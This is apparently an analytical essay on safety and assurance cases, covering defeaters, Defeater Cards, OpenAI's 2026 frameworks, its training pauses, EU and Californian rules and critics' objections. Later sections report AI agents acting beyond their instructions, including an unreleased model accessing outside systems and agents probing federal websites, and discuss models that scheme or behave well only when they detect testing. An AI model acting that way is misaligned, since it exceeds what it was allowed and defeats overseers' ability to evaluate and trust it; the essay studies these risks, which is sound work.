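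Twelve of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees had used defeaters, which are doubts about a safety case's argument. One said that their organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product. When it looked for doubts for the first time, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is a single recollection, and nobody knows whether any of them would have caused an accident, but it suggests that ordinary safety cases can miss many problems.

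Others pointed out that there is no rule for when to stop looking for doubts. Staff can also reword an ordinary claim as a doubt and then "resolve" it, which makes a case look more thoroughly tested than it is. A report that staff have resolved 40 of 42 doubts is therefore meaningless unless readers can see the doubts.

### A form for recording doubts

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard form for documenting a doubt, based on 16 criteria derived from a review of 46 papers. The card records which claim the doubt affects, who raised it and with what expertise, how serious it is, and what would bring it up again. It also records disagreements between reviewers and the risk that remains after a fix. For the X-ray tool, one card might cover the doubt that radiologists look less carefully at unflagged scans. The card would stay open until somebody had reread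 a sample of those scans.

Gohar and colleagues complain that many published doubts amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which leaves nothing to check. Their cards are much more specific. The main example is a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft and sometimes wavers when the sensors disagree.

The drone card also shows that a form is no substitute for thinking. It records that the problem delayed the drone's reaction on two of eight test flights and appeared in 15% of 100 test missions, but not how these figures relate. The remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would do nothing about radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. A reviewer can at least spot these gaps because the card includes the details.

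Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people fill in cards for trivial doubts and leave out the serious ones. The researchers have not yet tested the cards with users. A simple precaution would be to let anyone who works with the system open a card but let only someone outside the project close it.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Better records and reviews would help people write more honest assurance cases, but that doesn't show that the cases prevent harm. Habli and colleagues found that reports of successful projects with safety cases were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Stronger evidence is hard to get because the projects differ too much to compare, companies rarely publish their cases, and nobody builds the same aircraft with and without a safety case to compare the results.

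They also argue that researchers should compare safety cases with other things the same money could pay for, such as more testing or stricter technical standards, instead of asking whether safety cases "work". They would also like to know how a safety case helps, if it does. Engineers may come to understand a system better by writing the argument themselves. If so, software that generates the argument might remove the main benefit.

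Other safety activities also lack good evidence, but that does not justify spending a great deal on an assurance case. The hospital's decision record fits on a page and uses counts that staff already have, so it would be worth keeping even if the benefit were small. A consultant's report of several hundred pages would need much better evidence that it helps.

Some of that evidence should be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could take the records of a real deployment, plant several faults in them, such as an unapproved software version or a subgroup with too many misses, and ask reviewers to decide whether the system should keep running. Half the reviewers would use an assurance case and half would use a checklist with the same data, and both groups would have equal time. Comparing how many faults each group found and how many false alarms it raised would test whether the assurance case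 improved the reviewers' judgement.

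## Applying the steps to general-purpose models

The X-ray tool does one job, and radiologists find its misses within a day. General-purpose models, such as the frontier models behind ChatGPT, can draft letters, write software and answer chemistry questions for millions of people.

An organisation that uses a general-purpose model for one narrow task can still follow the earlier steps. If the hospital used one to draft discharge letters, it could require that at most 2% of drafts contain a wrong dose, have a doctor check every letter, and count the corrections. Its contract should also stop the supplier from changing the model without notice.

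The developer has a harder problem because it has to judge all the uses at once. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers usually limit their arguments to stated operating conditions and intended use, and leave attackers aside. A developer can't set those limits or ignore attackers when anyone can type anything into its model and some people want it to do harm.

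Nor can anyone manage the worst harms by setting a quarterly limit on incidents and then counting them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

Developers can count smaller failures in tests, but finding none doesn't rule out many in use. Suppose a model refuses all 100,000 dangerous requests in a test. By the rule of three, it might still comply with up to about 1 in 33,000. If users sent 10 million such requests a year, it could give about 300 dangerous answers. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, makes the same point about problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Attackers make such failures more frequent because they repeat and share whatever works.

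Capabilities can also change after testing. Further training can add abilities, and a model that fails a task alone may succeed with better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do. This makes it hard to argue from such a test that a model can't do something, because that claim needs an upper bound.

Finally, a model may behave differently in tests than in deployment. OpenAI wants its teams to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, according to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the company's September guidelines. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same kind add no evidence about how it will behave in deployment.

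Scheming means secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to cooperate. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that, according to OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A model that handled a million tasks a day and schemed in 1% of them would scheme in 10,000 tasks a day. The real rate could be much lower or higher if the tests don't closely resemble everyday work.

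### Limited capability or working safeguards

Developers can't count catastrophes, so they base their safety arguments on what would have to happen for a model to cause one. *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts these arguments into four categories. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, the developer can argue that safeguards would prevent one. The developer can also argue that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

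In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that a model cannot do serious harm in cyberattacks. The developer describes the ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent them, and uses the results to support the claim. Feakins and colleagues fault this framework for offering evidence without an argument.

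Claims about capability and claims about safeguards fail for different reasons:

| | Limited capability | Working safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a claim | The model can't carry out an attack on a well-defended network by itself | A skilled tester can't get the model's help with such an attack within 200 hours |
| Evidence | Results on test tasks; experts' attempts to bring out the ability | Testers' attempts to get past the safeguards; monitoring of real use |
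| Main assumption | The testers got the best performance the model can give | Attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers |
| What reopens it | Further training; new tools; a better way of using the model | A new way past the safeguards; wider access; a serious incident |

As models improve, a developer has to move from the left column to the right. That requires a largely new argument, and starting to write it only after the first one has failed is risky.

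Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the second capability tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. In the terms used for the hospital's claims, this means treating "undetermined" as "contradicted". The hospital could be more lenient because radiologists read every scan, but no comparable safeguard exists for a pandemic.

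However, the tiers are incomplete. OpenAI has none for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also does not quantify the "acceptable levels" to which safeguards must reduce risk. An outsider with enough access might be able to check which tier a model had reached, but not whether the remaining risk was low enough.

### When a developer has to revise the case

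In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed software that links safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case, so that developers can see which parts to revise when a monitored value changes. They demonstrated it on a template for offensive cyber capabilities. The software only helps keep a case current, and they accepted that the original argument still has to be correct.

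OpenAI's published process relies more on people's judgement. For each model, the company writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make that justification fail. This is close to listing defeaters in advance and is probably the most useful part of the framework. The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

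OpenAI also decides at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules.

The second exception is hard to justify. People may keep using the old model after the new one comes out, and the new release may be late. None of the triggers is numerical either, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a change was "material". A developer could fix this by setting thresholds, such as a specified improvement on one of the test tasks that support its claim.

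These rules come largely from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties are separate from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both the code and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

The EU code and SB 53 both require a yearly review of the company's overall framework. For individual models, SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but it has no equivalent of the EU code's six-month check. Suppose researchers discover that a cheap new tool lets an unchanged model do something its developer had said it couldn't. The EU code would require the developer to reassess the risk and update its report, but SB 53 probably wouldn't require a new report, because nobody had modified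 the model. The EU's approach is better for judging whether a deployment remains acceptable.

California's law has a different purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies can check what they say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

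### OpenAI's training pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to act on new evidence before a model's release. During internal cyber testing, an unreleased model had accessed outside systems in an incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face. Separately, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

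OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning that its models behave as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing when a model reached the Critical level.

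The pause is an example of a developer agreeing on a trigger in advance and then acting on it, at what OpenAI called great cost. For top-priority alerts, the company also rightly puts the burden of proof on the case for continuing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI was much vaguer about when to restart. It gave no date for resuming the largest run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The lack of a date isn't a problem in itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argued that pacing means taking as long as necessary to meet reasonable safety standards. But OpenAI's condition, "more evidence of alignment", doesn't specify how much evidence or what kind, so outsiders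 couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met it.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer. Its agents had acted beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, although they did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

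The incidents dated from the summer, so some may have happened before the new safeguards were in place. The second pause therefore doesn't mean that the first one failed. But the incidents show that a developer can learn of a problem weeks after it happened, even when it runs the model itself.

### The September guidelines

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, say that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways as they reach new levels of capability.

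In the procedure Bu summarizes, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

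The dissent report is much like the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop a run than to continue it, but the reviewers Bu lists all work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines would let auditors check the evidence, which could help if the auditors are independent and OpenAI has to respond to their findings.

Dissent reports are also of little use if employees are afraid to write them. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. The letter gives one side of a dispute, so it doesn't establish how widespread the fear is. OpenAI could help address the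 concern by publishing how often dissent reports change a decision.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier developers should use safety cases, but argue that developers have adopted the term without enough of the method. Clymer and colleagues and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) both justify safety cases partly by their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues point out that this justification no longer applies if developers leave out the practices those industries rely on.

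One criticism of assurance cases for frontier AI models is that they mostly justify release. By comparison, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what data to train it on and whether to adopt a design that makes its reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues sketch a case covering two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its real aims. The argument for each hazard covers development, release and later use.

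They also criticise how developers decide what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But the same fault in a model's goals could cause small harms in one setting and enormous ones in another, so a developer that records only the enormous ones may ignore early warnings.

The events of 2026 support the complaint about timing. OpenAI's problems arose during training and internal testing, while its May framework applies mainly to models already released to the public. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also finds that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's September guidelines move toward what Feakins and colleagues want, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers research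 and internal use as well as release.

### Does the established practice assume too much?

The best objection to Feakins and colleagues is that their methods require knowledge nobody has yet. An engine designer knows roughly how metal fails, but nobody can inspect a frontier model's training data and work out whether the model will deceive people. Long, a PhD student in York's safety assurance community, argues that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems about how intelligence works.

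Feakins and colleagues concede part of this. They expect many of their field's quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI, and say it is unclear which hazards developers should list. They suggest the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, but also note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem infinite. If so, no precaution would cost too much, and developers could never use ALARP to decide when they had done enough.

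The forum post *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* illustrates how much evidence a developer might need. It describes very favourable findings that would reduce the estimated chance of scheming to 3%, and gives only about a 15% chance of getting findings that good. To reduce that estimate to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence that was about 12 times as likely to appear if the model weren't scheming as if it were. Passing a few more tests wouldn't provide that evidence if a scheming model would pass them too. The percentages are one person's guesses, but the difficulty doesn't depend on the exact figures.

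Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and safety cases could become a stamp of approval. Blocking only dangerous releases would also not stop anyone from stealing a company's methods. Westover would rather slow development now, for instance by barring companies from using a model for AI research until six months after it was made.

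A delay like that is much easier to check than a safety case, but its length doesn't depend on how dangerous a particular model is, so six months could be too long for a harmless model and far too short for a dangerous one. Westover also wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a safety case should be enough to let a company proceed.

Much of the established practice doesn't depend on solving these scientific problems. A developer can keep a log of hazards from the start of training, name the person who accepts each remaining risk, and set a date on which that acceptance expires. These steps wouldn't show that a model is safe, but they would make it harder to keep the model deployed by default.

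Under the rule suggested earlier for severe harms, a system should run only while the evidence supports the claims made about it. If Westover is right, no developer can meet that standard for a model capable of causing a catastrophe, so the model shouldn't run. A developer that runs it anyway is accepting a risk it can't measure on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it, and should state this in its decision record.
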